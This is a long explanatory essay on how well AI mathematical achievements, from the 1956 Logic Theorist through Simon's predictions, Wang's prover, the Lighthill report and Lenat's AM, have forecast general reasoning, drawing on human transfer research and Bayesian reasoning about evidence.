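# How reliably mathematical success has forecast general reasoning in AI

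## What would it mean for mathematical success to forecast general reasoning?

Mathematics has served as a test of artificial intelligence (AI) since the field began. Programs were proving theorems in 1956, and in 2026 AI systems settled several famous open problems. At many points in between, some observers took the latest result as a sign that machines were learning to reason in general, while others said the machine could do only mathematics. The two camps disagree about how much a result in mathematics should change anyone's estimate of what a system can do in other areas.

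General reasoning here means the ability to solve unfamiliar problems across many fields, including ones where answers are hard to check. A judge weighing a novel legal argument needs it, as does a doctor facing unusual symptoms. A mathematical success is narrow if it does not by itself show ability at anything else.

General reasoning is hard to measure. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) quotes the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who described intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Nobody can test a system in every environment, so examiners have to choose a sample. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, takes its sample from human psychology. It tests an AI system on each ability in a standard classification of human mental abilities, such as working memory and the ability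 to solve novel problems.

There remains the matter of adding up the scores. Suppose a system gets 100 in mathematics and 20 in each of four other fields. Its average is 36, the same as that of a system with 36 in everything, although the two could hardly be less alike. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) deals with this by replacing the ordinary average with a family of averages:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

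The s's are the scores in n fields, and p sets how far a strong field can make up for a weak one. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, weak scores count for more. The lopsided system's score drops from 36 at p = 1 to about 28 as p approaches 0 and about 24 at p = −1, while the even system's score stays at 36. The formula improves on the ordinary average, but it doesn't help with problems whose answers are hard to check. Reasoning about those problems is the hardest part of general reasoning to measure, because a scored test needs an answer key or a trusted marker.

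### The machines and their tests

Some of the programs in this history are dedicated systems, which were built for one kind of mathematical task and cannot attempt others. Most of the rest are language models, which learn from a vast body of text to predict what comes next and can therefore produce text. A general-purpose model is a language model that can attempt tasks in any field, as long as they are put into words.

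After that first stage, developers usually train a model further. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning (RL), it tries problems and receives a reward for good results, which in mathematics usually means correct answers. RL works most easily on verifiable tasks, where a computer can check the result automatically and with little computation. Mathematics has many such tasks. A program can compare a final number with the correct one, and it can check every step of a formal proof, which is written in an exact notation for this purpose.

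Researchers compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. Contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's problems or near copies of them, removes much of the benchmark's value. AI developers also use the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest in which school students face six proof problems for a maximum of 42 points.

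### Three claims that sound like one

Someone who says that mathematical success forecasts general reasoning could mean any of three things. The first is correlation, where systems that are good at mathematics tend to be good at other things. The second is transfer, where training on mathematics improves performance on other kinds of task. The third is that mathematics is a leading indicator, where mathematical performance rises first and performance elsewhere rises later, whether or not one causes the other.

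An invented example shows how these can differ. Several companies build models, and an examiner gives each model a mathematics test and a law test, both scored out of 100.

Suppose first that the companies differ only in wealth. The richest company's model scores 90 in both mathematics and law, and the poorest company's scores 50 in both, so the correlation is perfect. But when engineers give the weaker model another month of mathematics training, its law score stays at 50, so there is no transfer. Mathematics scores also don't rise before law scores, since at every company the two rise in the same month.

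Now suppose the companies have equal budgets, and a model with no special training would score 50 in each subject. One company spends its whole budget on mathematics, and its model scores 85 in mathematics and 55 in law. Its rival spends its whole budget on law, and its model scores 50 in mathematics and 85 in law. Mathematics training raised the first model's law score by five points, so some of the training did transfer. But the model with the better mathematics score has the worse law score, and neither subject's scores rose before the other's.

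Finally, suppose the companies learn to mark mathematics automatically two years before they learn to mark legal work. In the first year, mathematics scores range from 60 to 90, while every model gets 50 in law. Two years later, every model gets 95 in mathematics, and law scores range from 60 to 90 because the companies have begun training on law. Mathematics scores rise before law scores, but a higher mathematics score does not go with a higher law score in either year, and training on mathematics does not cause the gain in law.

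A forecaster doesn't need transfer if there is a stable correlation or a reliable lead, but knowing the cause of a pattern helps to tell when it will fail. In the example of rich and poor companies, mathematics scores predict law scores only as long as each company spends evenly on the two subjects. If one company shifts its spending to mathematics, perhaps because mathematics makes headlines, a forecast based on the old correlation will overestimate its model's law score. Correlation and transfer need separate evidence, the first from comparisons of benchmark scores and the second from training experiments.

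### What mathematics predicts in people

Inferring general ability from mathematical ability feels natural because the inference is often right about people. Attridge and Inglis (2013), in *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills*, quote Plato's remark that people with a talent for calculation are "generally quick at every other kind of knowledge", which is a claim of correlation. Plato also made a claim of transfer when he added that training in arithmetic makes even the dull quicker.

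People who are good at mathematics tend to be good at other kinds of thinking too, as Plato claimed. *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations* (Niileksela, Hajovsky and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 47,000 correlations from the manuals of 122 standardised test batteries. Every average correlation between a mental ability and a mathematical skill was positive. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.) Mathematical skills correlated at 0.52 on average with fluid reasoning, the ability to solve novel problems without relying on learned methods, against 0.40 with short-term working memory and 0.30 with visual processing. The figure for fluid reasoning is somewhat inflated, because many of the quantitative reasoning tests behind it used numbers and required some knowledge of arithmetic.

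The link also holds over years. *Intelligence and educational achievement* (Deary, Strand and colleagues, 2007) compared the general intelligence of more than 70,000 English children at age 11 with their national examination results at 16. Intelligence accounted for 58.6% of the variation in mathematics results, the highest share of any of the 25 subjects, against 48% in English and 18.1% in art and design. Psychologists call the common element in such scores *g*, for general factor. It is a statistical summary of the tendency for people who do well on one mental test to do well on others, and it doesn't explain why they do. An employer who hires a mathematics graduate for a job with no mathematics in it is relying on this pattern, and the graduate can do the job well even if studying mathematics never improved anyone's other abilities.

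### Whether practice spreads

In 1901 the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested transfer directly by measuring people's skill at one task, training them on another until they improved, and then measuring the first task again. In one experiment people guessed the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. They got much better, but the improvement carried over only in part to other shapes. Skill was uneven even within the training range. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for an area of 41 and only 3.1 for an area of 42. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that improvement probably carries over only where two tasks have identical elements, such as a shared habit or piece of knowledge.

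They also saw that a correlation between two abilities could come from inborn capacity, without any transfer. They then argued that the absence of a correlation rules out transfer, which is too strong. In the equal-budgets example, transfer occurred but the correlation was negative, because whoever trained on one subject neglected the other.

Attridge and Inglis studied something closer to mathematics than judging rectangles. They followed students in England through their first year of optional mathematics, from about age 16, alongside students of English literature who had dropped mathematics. Forty-four mathematics students and 38 literature students took the tests at both the start and end of the year. The main test concerned conditional statements, such as "if there is a T on the card, then there is a 7". From this rule and a T, it is valid to infer a 7. From the rule and the absence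 of a 7, it is valid to infer that there is no T, which is called *modus tollens*. It is invalid to infer a T from a 7, or the absence of a 7 from the absence of a T.

The course taught none of this, and only one of the 929 examination questions that Attridge and Inglis checked contained an explicit "if … then" sentence. Yet while the literature students did not change over the year, the mathematics students came to accept the plain forward inference more often and both mistaken inferences less often, which seems to support Plato. But they also became less willing to accept *modus tollens*, which is valid. Their answers had moved towards what psychologists call the "defective" reading, on which a rule about T cards is irrelevant unless there is a T. Attridge and Inglis suggest that school mathematics drills students in working forwards from an assumption, as when solving an equation, but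 gives them little practice in working backwards.

So a particular habit did transfer. But over the year, the mathematics students did not improve significantly more than the literature students on Raven's matrices, a pattern puzzle used to measure general ability, or on a short test of the tendency to check one's first answer. The mathematics students had also started the year well ahead on Raven's matrices, averaging 9.6 out of 18 against 6.9. They had chosen their subject rather than being randomly assigned to it, so students required to take mathematics might not show the same change.

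This kind of selection makes most of the evidence hard to interpret. Cresswell and Speelman (2020), in *Does mathematics training lead to better logical thinking and reasoning?*, gave reasoning puzzles to 197 people at an Australian university, from students with weak school mathematics to research mathematicians. On a notoriously hard puzzle about testing an "if … then" rule with four cards, 5% of the weakest group and 37% of the academics succeeded. Training could explain the gap, but so could logical people being more likely to continue in mathematics. Overall, the academics did not reliably beat first-year students on the advanced course, despite many more years of mathematics. If training had kept improving general logic, the academics should have done reliably better, unless the puzzles were too easy to show the difference.

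Chess and music offer a cleaner comparison because researchers have run experiments on them. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reports that chess players outscore other people on mental tests by about half a standard deviation (the usual unit for the spread of scores). Teaching children music seemed to raise their other abilities by 0.25 standard deviations when the comparison group did nothing special, but by only 0.03 when that group had some other new activity. The gain from working-memory exercises shrank similarly, from 0.18 to 0.05, although the exercises did improve performance on other memory tasks. Only one chess study had an active comparison group, which is too few to settle much.

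Skills can even fail to transfer from one kind of arithmetic to another. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, tested 1,436 children who worked in Indian markets. Nearly all calculated well at their stalls, yet they could not solve sums of equal or lesser difficulty in the abstract form that schools use. Children from nearby schools had the opposite trouble, and only 1% of them solved a market problem that more than a third of the working children got right.

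The strongest evidence on the other side concerns schooling as a whole. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, pooled 142 estimates from studies that tried to separate the effect of education from the tendency of able children to stay in school. Starting school a year earlier came with a gain of 5.23 IQ points, an extra year of basic education with 2.06, and an extra year of higher education with 1.20. A later reply, *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, disputes the gain from higher education but accepts that the research designs for the early years are strong. Those designs use birthday cut-offs, which put children of nearly the same age a school year apart. Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022) used such a cut-off in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence* and found that schooling raised both working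 memory and fluid intelligence among 6,567 children.

Learning can also transfer between subjects. Gilbert and Kim (2026), in *Mapping the Mechanisms of Interdisciplinary Learning Transfer from Reading to Math Achievement*, analysed a trial that randomly assigned 30 American schools to either a three-year reading programme or a much shorter version of it. Pupils on the full programme did better in mathematics 14 months after it ended, and their better reading explained about half the gain. The mathematics test consisted mostly of word problems, so the result may fit Thorndike and Woodworth's view that transfer depends on what two tasks have in common. Bertocchi, Bonacini and colleagues (2025), in *Math Exposure and University Performance*, used data on twins to show that studying more mathematics at school improved results at university, though many university courses use mathematics directly.

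On this evidence, years of broad schooling raise general ability, while studying mathematics alone mainly teaches particular habits of inference. That is too little transfer to explain correlations of 0.5 and above, so most of the link between people's performance in mathematics and in other areas must come from shared causes, such as general ability and good schooling.

### Why a good test for people can mislead about machines

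When mathematical skill and general reasoning have a common cause, mathematics is a useful sign of general reasoning only among those who share that cause. People have similar brains and childhoods, and limited time to practise. Someone who solves new problems in advanced mathematics has almost certainly learned to read and to follow an argument along the way, and has not done it by memorising a million worked solutions.

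None of this has to be true of a machine. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any person but can only do arithmetic. A dedicated prover may search through more steps in a minute than a mathematician could in a lifetime, and a language model may have seen the test problem during training. In each case the score is real, but the system reached it without the usual learning and whatever else a person would have picked up from it.

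*A Definition of AGI* documents one such mismatch in AI systems from October 2025, which did impressively on complex benchmarks but solved only about half of a set of assessments that were often simple for people. Those scores are already out of date, but hardly anyone has a profile like that. Testing each human ability separately would address this, though psychologists drew up their list of abilities from the way scores cluster among people, and machine abilities may cluster differently. Human tests can also understate how well a machine reasons, because a model that reasons well may still fail a picture puzzle if it reads images poorly.

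### How far one success should move an estimate

Probability theory gives a way to put this precisely. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the chance of seeing it if a hypothesis is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Bayes' rule then gives the new odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are invented. An observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's new general-purpose model reasons generally, so the odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25.

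The observer then learns that a dedicated prover from the same company has proved a hard theorem. The chance of such a success might be 60% if the company has a general-purpose model that reasons generally and 50% if it doesn't, since a prover can work without one. The likelihood ratio is 60/50, or 1.2, which raises the odds to 0.30 and the probability to 23%.

Suppose instead that the general-purpose model itself solves a set of new and varied problems. The chance of this is again 60% if the model reasons generally, but only 10% if it does not. The ratio of these chances is 6, so the odds that the model reasons generally rise to 1.5 and the probability to 60%.

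| Evidence | Chance if the model reasons generally | Chance if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dedicated prover succeeds | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 23% |
| The general-purpose model succeeds on new problems | 60% | 10% | 6 | 60% |

Both successes were equally likely if the company's model reasons generally, so they differ as evidence only in how likely each was without general reasoning. A theorem's difficulty, which is what usually impresses people, is therefore a poor guide to its value as evidence. Contamination weakens the evidence by making success more likely without general reasoning. If the "new" problems may have been in the training data, the chance of success might become 75% with general reasoning and 50% without it. The ratio then falls to 1.5, and the probability that the model reasons generally rises to only 27%.

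Two independent successes, each with a likelihood ratio of 6, would raise the observer's probability that the model reasons generally from 20% to 90%. But if the second success comes from the same model on similar problems, the observer should expect it after the first whether or not the model reasons generally, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

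## What did the first theorem-proving programs lead people to expect?

In 1956 Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology produced the Logic Theorist, a program that found proofs in logic. They wanted a theory of the mind more than a tool for mathematicians. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958), they wrote that such a theory should predict how someone will perform on a given task and explain which processes that person uses.

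They took their test problems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic. Its second chapter covers the propositional calculus, the simplest part of logic, which deals with whole statements and the words that connect them: "not" (¬), "or" (∨), "and", and "if … then" (→).

### How the Logic Theorist found a proof

The Logic Theorist started from the theorem it had to prove and searched backwards for known results that would yield it. Working forward from the axioms can produce true statements forever without reaching the theorem.

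The program tried substitution first, replacing the letters in a known theorem to see whether the result matched the goal. If that failed, it tried detachment. To prove B, it looked for a known theorem of the form A → B and then made A its new goal. If the goal was itself an "if … then" statement, such as A → C, it could also use chaining. It looked for a known theorem A → B and then tried to prove B → C, or looked for a known theorem B → C and then tried to prove A → B. It tried the same methods in turn on each new goal.

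A short example is theorem 2.45 of *Principia*, ¬(p ∨ q) → ¬p. By this theorem, if it is neither raining nor snowing, then it is not raining.

1. No substitution in a known theorem gives the goal.
2. The program turns to detachment and looks for a theorem whose right-hand side has the same form as the goal. Theorem 2.16, (A → B) → (¬B → ¬A), fits if A is p and B is p ∨ q.
3. The left-hand side of theorem 2.16 now becomes the new goal, which is p → (p ∨ q).
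4. Theorem 2.2, A → (A ∨ B), gives this by substitution, and the proof is complete.

The program took 12 minutes to find this proof. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the chapter, and most of the 14 failures came when it ran out of time or memory. For theorem 2.85 it found a more elegant proof than the one in the book. According to Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children*, the program's creators wrote an article on the new proof with the program as a co-author, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* would not publish it.

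History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program* is too generous in crediting the program with proving theorems as well as a talented mathematician. The theorems resemble the early exercises in a logic course, and a talented mathematician would not fail on more than a quarter of them, as the program did.

### Geometry, calculus and a "general" problem solver

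Herbert Gelernter's Geometry Theorem Machine, which proved its first theorem at IBM in 1959, also worked backwards. To prove that two lines in a figure have the same length, it might try to show that they are matching sides of two congruent triangles (triangles of the same shape and size). But a figure can contain many pairs of triangles, and most pairs are not congruent, so a program can waste time trying to prove that they are.

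To remedy this, Gelernter gave the program a diagram as coordinates for each point. The program checked each subgoal against the diagram before working on it, and dropped any that were false there. A statement can be true in a diagram by accident, so the program still had to prove the subgoals that remained. Gelernter and two colleagues reported in 1960 that the program had solved many problems from school textbooks and final examinations, including some that would trouble an average pupil.

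The program's most famous proof shows that a triangle with equal sides AB and AC also has equal angles at B and C. Schoolbook proofs usually add a line down the middle, but the program compared triangle ABC with its mirror image, ACB. All three sides match, so the triangles are congruent and the angles are equal. W. Ross Ashby, a leading figure in the field, wrote in a review that the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had failed to notice this proof. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) pointed out in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* that Pappus had given the same proof in about AD 300.

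*A heuristic program that solves symbolic integration problems in freshman calculus* (Slagle, 1961) described SAINT, a program for finding a function from its rate of change. To integrate x cos(x²), for example, SAINT would first look in a table of standard integrals. It would then try steps that nearly always help, such as moving a constant outside the integral. If those failed, it would try steps that only might help, such as writing u for x². That turns the problem into half the integral of cos u, which is in the table, so the answer is ½ sin(x²) plus a constant. When several approaches were available, the program usually took the one that looked simplest.

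SAINT solved 52 of the 54 problems that Slagle took from first-year calculus examinations at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in an average of two minutes each. But SAINT could only integrate, whereas a student with that record would probably be good at other subjects too. In 1967 a successor at MIT handled harder integrals with much less searching, because its programmer had built in more knowledge of integration. The program got better at mathematics by becoming more specialised, which is a reason to doubt that mathematical programs would grow into general ones.

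Newell, Shaw and Simon took the opposite approach with the General Problem Solver (GPS), which separated its problem-solving method from the facts about any particular problem. GPS compared the current situation with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked for an action that reduces differences of that kind. If it could not yet take that action, it set a new goal of reaching a situation where it could. In this way it solved the puzzle of the missionaries and cannibals, who must all cross a river in a small boat without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank.

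The method was general, but a person had to describe each new problem to GPS in a suitable notation, list the possible actions, and say which differences each action would reduce. For many problems, that is most of the work of solving them. Newell admitted in 1962 that most of the problems of organising such programs were at least partly unsolved, and the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024) describes how he increasingly devoted his career to overcoming the inflexibility of these early models.

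### Four predictions for 1967

Simon drew far larger conclusions in November 1957, in a speech to the Operations Research Society of America that he had written with Newell. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints much of it. Simon began with what he called well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by known methods. He said that most of an executive's important decisions are different. Some are about words, such as drafting a sick-leave policy, and some have a vague goal, such as judging the quality of an educational system. He added that nobody had a workable procedure for most practical problems.

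Simon then announced that computers were beginning to solve ill-structured problems as well, using heuristics, or rules of thumb that often work but are not guaranteed to. "There are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create," he said, and he expected them to handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind in a "visible future". He made four predictions for the next ten years.

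| Prediction for 1967 | When it came true |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | 1997, in effect, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1996 on a generous reading, and beyond dispute by 2026 |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | No agreed date |
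| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or qualitative statements about programs | Not yet |

When a computer first proved an important theorem depends on what counts as important and how much of the work the computer must do. Math Scholar's *AI's rocky start* gives Thomas Hales's 2003 proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, as perhaps the best example of a computer proving a theorem, but Hales devised that proof and used the computer for its enormous calculations. A better candidate is the Robbins problem, a question in algebra from the 1930s that a program settled in 1996 by finding the proof itself. Few people outside the subject had heard of it, unlike the famous problems that AI systems settled in 2026.

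The prediction about music has no clear date of fulfillment because critics never agreed on a test. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon mistook a computer's imitation of Bach for a piece by Bach, but the audience was not a panel of critics. Computer models became common in psychology but did not take over most of the field.

Mathematics supplied only part of the evidence for these predictions. Simon called the theorem prover the most completely described of the heuristic programs, and it was the obvious basis for the prediction about theorems. He also said that researchers were using it to predict how people behave when they solve the same problems, which lent some support to the prediction about psychology. The speech also cited programs that played checkers, designed electric motors, composed music and learned to recognise letters. A chess expert whose recollections appear on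 the Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* page traced the chess prediction to RAND's work on a chess program, and remembered laughing at it "because I knew too much about chess". In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon cited their experience with "logic and chess" as grounds for saying that only moderate extrapolation from existing programs was needed.

The最 weakest and most important step in the extrapolation was from logic to ill-structured problems. Like drafting a policy, the Logic Theorist's work involved symbols instead of numbers, but it had an exact goal, and anyone could check whether the program had reached it. A proof of theorem 2.45 is no evidence that a machine can judge a school system, where people disagree about what success would be.

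The speech drew heavy criticism from psychologists and mathematicians, as Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount. But Simon went further in his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. He predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in 1985 no machine came close to that.

Simon called his four earlier predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" in an email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), and said that in the equivalent position he would make them again. He had reason to be pleased with the direction chess and theorem proving had taken. But he had given a date, 1967, without the probabilities that many modern forecasters attach to theirs, and anyone who planned around it would have been wrong by decades.

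### Wang's three seconds

In the summer of 1958 the logician Hao Wang programmed an IBM computer to prove theorems from the same book. *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (Wang, 1960) reported that the program proved all 52 of the Logic Theorist's test theorems in under five minutes, most of it spent reading input and printing results. It proved theorem 2.45 in about three seconds, compared with 12 minutes for the Logic Theorist. It also proved theorem 2.31 in about six seconds, after the Logic Theorist had given up on it after 23 minutes. Wang's faster computer explains only a small part of the difference.

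Wang's program also worked backwards, but it never had to guess. It wrote each problem as two lists of statements with an arrow (⇒) between them, meaning that if everything on the left is true, then at least one thing on the right is true. Fixed rules removed one connecting word at a time. Here is theorem 2.45 again:

1. ¬(p ∨ q) ⇒ ¬p
2. ⇒ ¬p, p ∨ q (a statement loses its "not" when it moves to the other side)
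3. p ⇒ p ∨ q (the same rule, in the other direction)
4. p ⇒ p, q (on the right, a comma can replace "or")

The letter p now appears on both sides, so the last line must be true, and so must the first. Some rules split a problem into two, but every rule leaves fewer connecting words, so the process must end. If it ends in a line with no letter on both sides, the original statement is not a theorem and the program has found a counterexample.

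Newell, Shaw and Simon had considered and rejected mechanical procedures. They estimated that one procedure would need thousands of years to prove theorem 2.45. Wang replied that they had chosen a particularly inefficient procedure for the comparison. He also complained that "heuristic" was supposed to mean the art of discovery but often meant only a method that might not work.

Their best defence is that they wanted to model human thought, and people don't prove theorems the way Wang's program did. That is fair, and a slow program can be a good psychological theory. But Wang had shown that a machine could pass the whole test with no insight, so passing most of it was very weak evidence of general reasoning.

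The test was also easier than it had seemed. The first five chapters of *Principia* use only the propositional calculus. The next five use the predicate calculus, a richer logic that includes "all" and "some". No mechanical procedure can decide every statement in the predicate calculus, but Wang was surprised to find that all the book's theorems in it belong to a small part that a fairly simple procedure can decide. His unfinished program for this part proved about 85% of more than 150 theorems in about an hour.

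Another of Wang's programs did worse at a task closer to Simon's second prediction. In an hour it generated about 14,000 statements, tested each one, and kept about 1,000 theorems as nontrivial. The program proved statements easily, but Wang was disappointed because his crude rules for selecting worthwhile theorems had let through too many trivial ones.

Wang expected machines to prove difficult new theorems in the "not too remote future", and he hoped to achieve originality "with plodding". He didn't think this required a machine with a mind like a person's.

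### Why short proofs were a poor guide to long ones

Wang's procedure worked because each step made the problem simpler. Most of mathematics offers no such luxury, and a program has to choose among many possible steps without knowing which of them lead anywhere. If there are b choices at each step and the proof has d steps, the number of possible sequences is b multiplied by itself d times:

number of sequences = bᵈ

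Researchers call this growth the combinatorial explosion. Suppose a computer can try 1,000 sequences a second. The table shows how long it would need to try every possible sequence, first with ten choices at each step and then with a good heuristic that cuts the ten to three.

| Steps in the proof | Ten choices per step | Three choices per step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 second | 0.03 seconds |
| 6 | 17 minutes | 0.7 seconds |
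| 12 | 32 years | 9 minutes |
| 24 | 32 trillion years | 9 years |

The heuristic cuts the time for a twelve-step proof from 32 years to nine minutes, which might well impress anyone who saw it. But if the proof is twice as long, the program is stuck again. Faster hardware helps surprisingly little. With ten choices per step, a computer 1,000 times as fast can manage proofs only three steps longer in the same time. A program can therefore solve nearly every easy problem in a field and almost none of the hard ones, and its record on the easy ones gives little indication that it will fail on the others.

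### Dreyfus and the pattern of early success

RAND hired Dreyfus as a consultant to assess its AI research. According to Brey (2001), Dreyfus concluded that the programs had shown that computers could solve certain specific types of problem, but had given no insight into intelligence itself. Dreyfus thought the field had been misled by a belief that intelligent activities differ only in complexity. If that were so, a program that proves simple theorems would already be some way towards performing all other intelligent activities.

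His evidence was a pattern he saw across the field, in which early, dramatic success led to optimism and then to unexpected difficulty. Gelernter had written in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but by 1965 they had not done so. Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960. American government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation after early progress convinced many researchers that a working system was close. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel explained that these researchers had quickly solved many problems and thought only a few remained, but the ones they had solved were the easiest.

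Dreyfus's explanation went beyond what his evidence supported. He argued that people rely on three abilities that no digital computer could have. A chess player notices the promising part of the board without going through the alternatives one by one. Someone solving a problem sees which features are essential, while a machine has to use trial and error. And a listener understands an ambiguous sentence from its context without listing all its possible meanings. Dreyfus concluded that progress in areas that need these abilities would require an entirely different kind of computer.

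The MIT mathematician Seymour Papert wrote a long, angry reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He mocked Dreyfus, a philosopher, for arguing that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. His more serious charge was that Dreyfus took his own failure to imagine how a program could do something as a reason to think that no program could. Papert also defended Simon against claims he considered defamatory.

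Papert was right about the logic. Dreyfus had written that no program could play even amateur chess, and in 1967 an MIT program beat him. Digital computers have since overtaken people at chess and now translate well, so those tasks did not require an entirely different sort of computer. But Dreyfus judged the programs of his own day better than their creators had, because he saw that their successes did not show the way to general intelligence. His mistake was to conclude that digital computers could never get there.

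### The Lighthill report

As applications for AI funding increased, Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician, for an outsider's opinion of the field. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The council published his report in 1973, and Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report* page reproduces it.

Lighthill divided AI research into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, in which machines take over specific human tasks, and he put theorem proving there. Category C was using computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B, which he called both "Building Robots" and "Bridge", was supposed to connect the two and make AI a single subject. He saw respectable progress in A and C, though often less than people had expected, and found B even more disappointing. On this view, a good theorem prover was useful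 automation, to be judged like any other, and nobody should expect it to show how to build a general intelligence.

The combinatorial explosion was central to Lighthill's case. As the *Lighthill report* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki summarises it, general methods quickly became too slow to be practical, and programs needed detailed rules for each kind of problem. He expected that within 25 years automation would be ordinary engineering, the study of the brain would have merged with psychology and neurobiology, and researchers would have given up on category B. They had not given up by 1998, so his long-range forecast failed too. According to Chilton Computing, the report led British academics and funders to lose confidence in AI for almost a decade.

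The council printed comments alongside the report, including one from Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who proposed the name "cognitive science" for the part of AI that studies the mind. John McCarthy, a founder of the field, wrote the fullest reply. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, he objected that Lighthill's categories left out AI's main scientific purpose, studying how problem solving works regardless of who or what does it. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead "whether the apparatus is made of neurons or transistors". He added that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the start and used heuristics to reduce it.

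McCarthy conceded, though, that some people had briefly been too optimistic about what general-purpose heuristics for theorem proving could do. Every now and then, he wrote, someone invented a general scheme that was supposed to handle any problem once it had the right knowledge. One of his examples was GPS, and he said that belief in it had led to mistaken published predictions. He thought one of these schemes would probably work eventually, but wished their inventors would express their hopes more guardedly. He had been too optimistic himself, losing a £250 bet on the progress of chess programs by 1978.

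McCarthy also accused his colleagues of the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something no computer has done before and writes a paper that only announces it. The field's newsletter printed the results of computer chess tournaments as if the players were people whose thoughts nobody could inspect. McCarthy wanted to know why a program had missed the right move, what kind of position had defeated it, and how a later program might recognise such positions.

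## Why did later machine proofs and discoveries say so little about general reasoning?

The programs of the 1950s and 1960s worked on problems that people gave them. *AM* (Lenat, 1976) describes a later program that developed new mathematical concepts and decided for itself which to explore, without a set theorem to prove. Douglas Lenat built it in the mid-1970s as a doctoral student at Stanford University. In a draft of his thesis abstract, he treated mathematics as "a type of intelligent behavior", so he meant the program to show something about intelligence beyond mathematics.

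### How AM found the prime numbers

AM started with about 250 heuristics and about a hundred concepts from elementary set theory, such as the union of two sets. Each concept was a partly empty record, with places for a definition, examples and so on. The program also kept an agenda of tasks, with reasons for doing each one. A task might be to define a new concept, or to look for patterns in the examples of an old one. AM took the task with the strongest reasons and applied the relevant heuristics, which often added new tasks to the agenda.

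Its route to the prime numbers went roughly like this:

1. AM already had multiplication. One heuristic suggested running an operation backwards, which gave the divisors of a number.
2. Another heuristic suggested looking at extreme cases, so AM collected numbers with very few divisors.
3. Only 1 has a single divisor. The numbers with two are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on, and the numbers with three are 4, 9, 25, 49 and so on.
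4. Every number in the second list is the square of a number in the first. This pattern gave AM a reason to keep studying the numbers with two divisors, which are the primes.

Lenat (1977), in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, reported that the program AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts in one hour, including the natural numbers. It also identified theorems such as unique factorisation, by which every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way. AM could not prove anything and identified these theorems only by checking that they held in its examples.

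In the lecture *The Ubiquity of Discovery*, Lenat (1977) said that the same kinds of heuristics, or rules of thumb, guide everyday problem solving and the work of scientists and artists. If so, a program that finds prime numbers by following such rules has a small part of an ability that people use everywhere.

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) objected that AM's techniques were obscure despite its impressive performance. They saw this as an example of a wider habit in AI of building large, impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them. The thesis on AM listed more than 240 rules, but the code had only about 150, some of them very big. This matters for judging AM's success as evidence, because nobody could tell from the published account how much of that success came from rules that are useful in many fields, such as "look at extreme cases", and how much came from rules that happened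 to suit number theory. Rules of the second kind may have worked because their author knew where the program ought to end up.

### Why the method worked in mathematics

Lenat came to think that AM's discoveries owed much to its programming language, Lisp. AM stored each concept as a short piece of Lisp code and made new concepts by altering that code. John McCarthy had based Lisp on ideas from the foundations of mathematics.

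Lisp treats a list as a first item followed by the rest of the list. Two lists are therefore equal if both are empty, or if neither is empty, their first items are equal, and the rests of the lists are equal. Crudely deleting the condition about first items turns this test for equality into a test for whether the two lists have the same length, which is the idea behind counting.

Lenat's program AM eventually stopped making progress, apparently because it could not find new heuristics for the new areas of mathematics it had opened up. Lenat therefore tried to treat heuristics as another subject for the program to explore. But when it edited the code of useful heuristics, the results were almost always useless, and often worse than useless. *EURISKO* explains that such edits had often produced good mathematics only because Lisp and mathematics are so closely related. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear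 to Work*, by Lenat and Brown, likewise traces AM's success to the way it represented concepts, and asks where the meaning of its discoveries lay.

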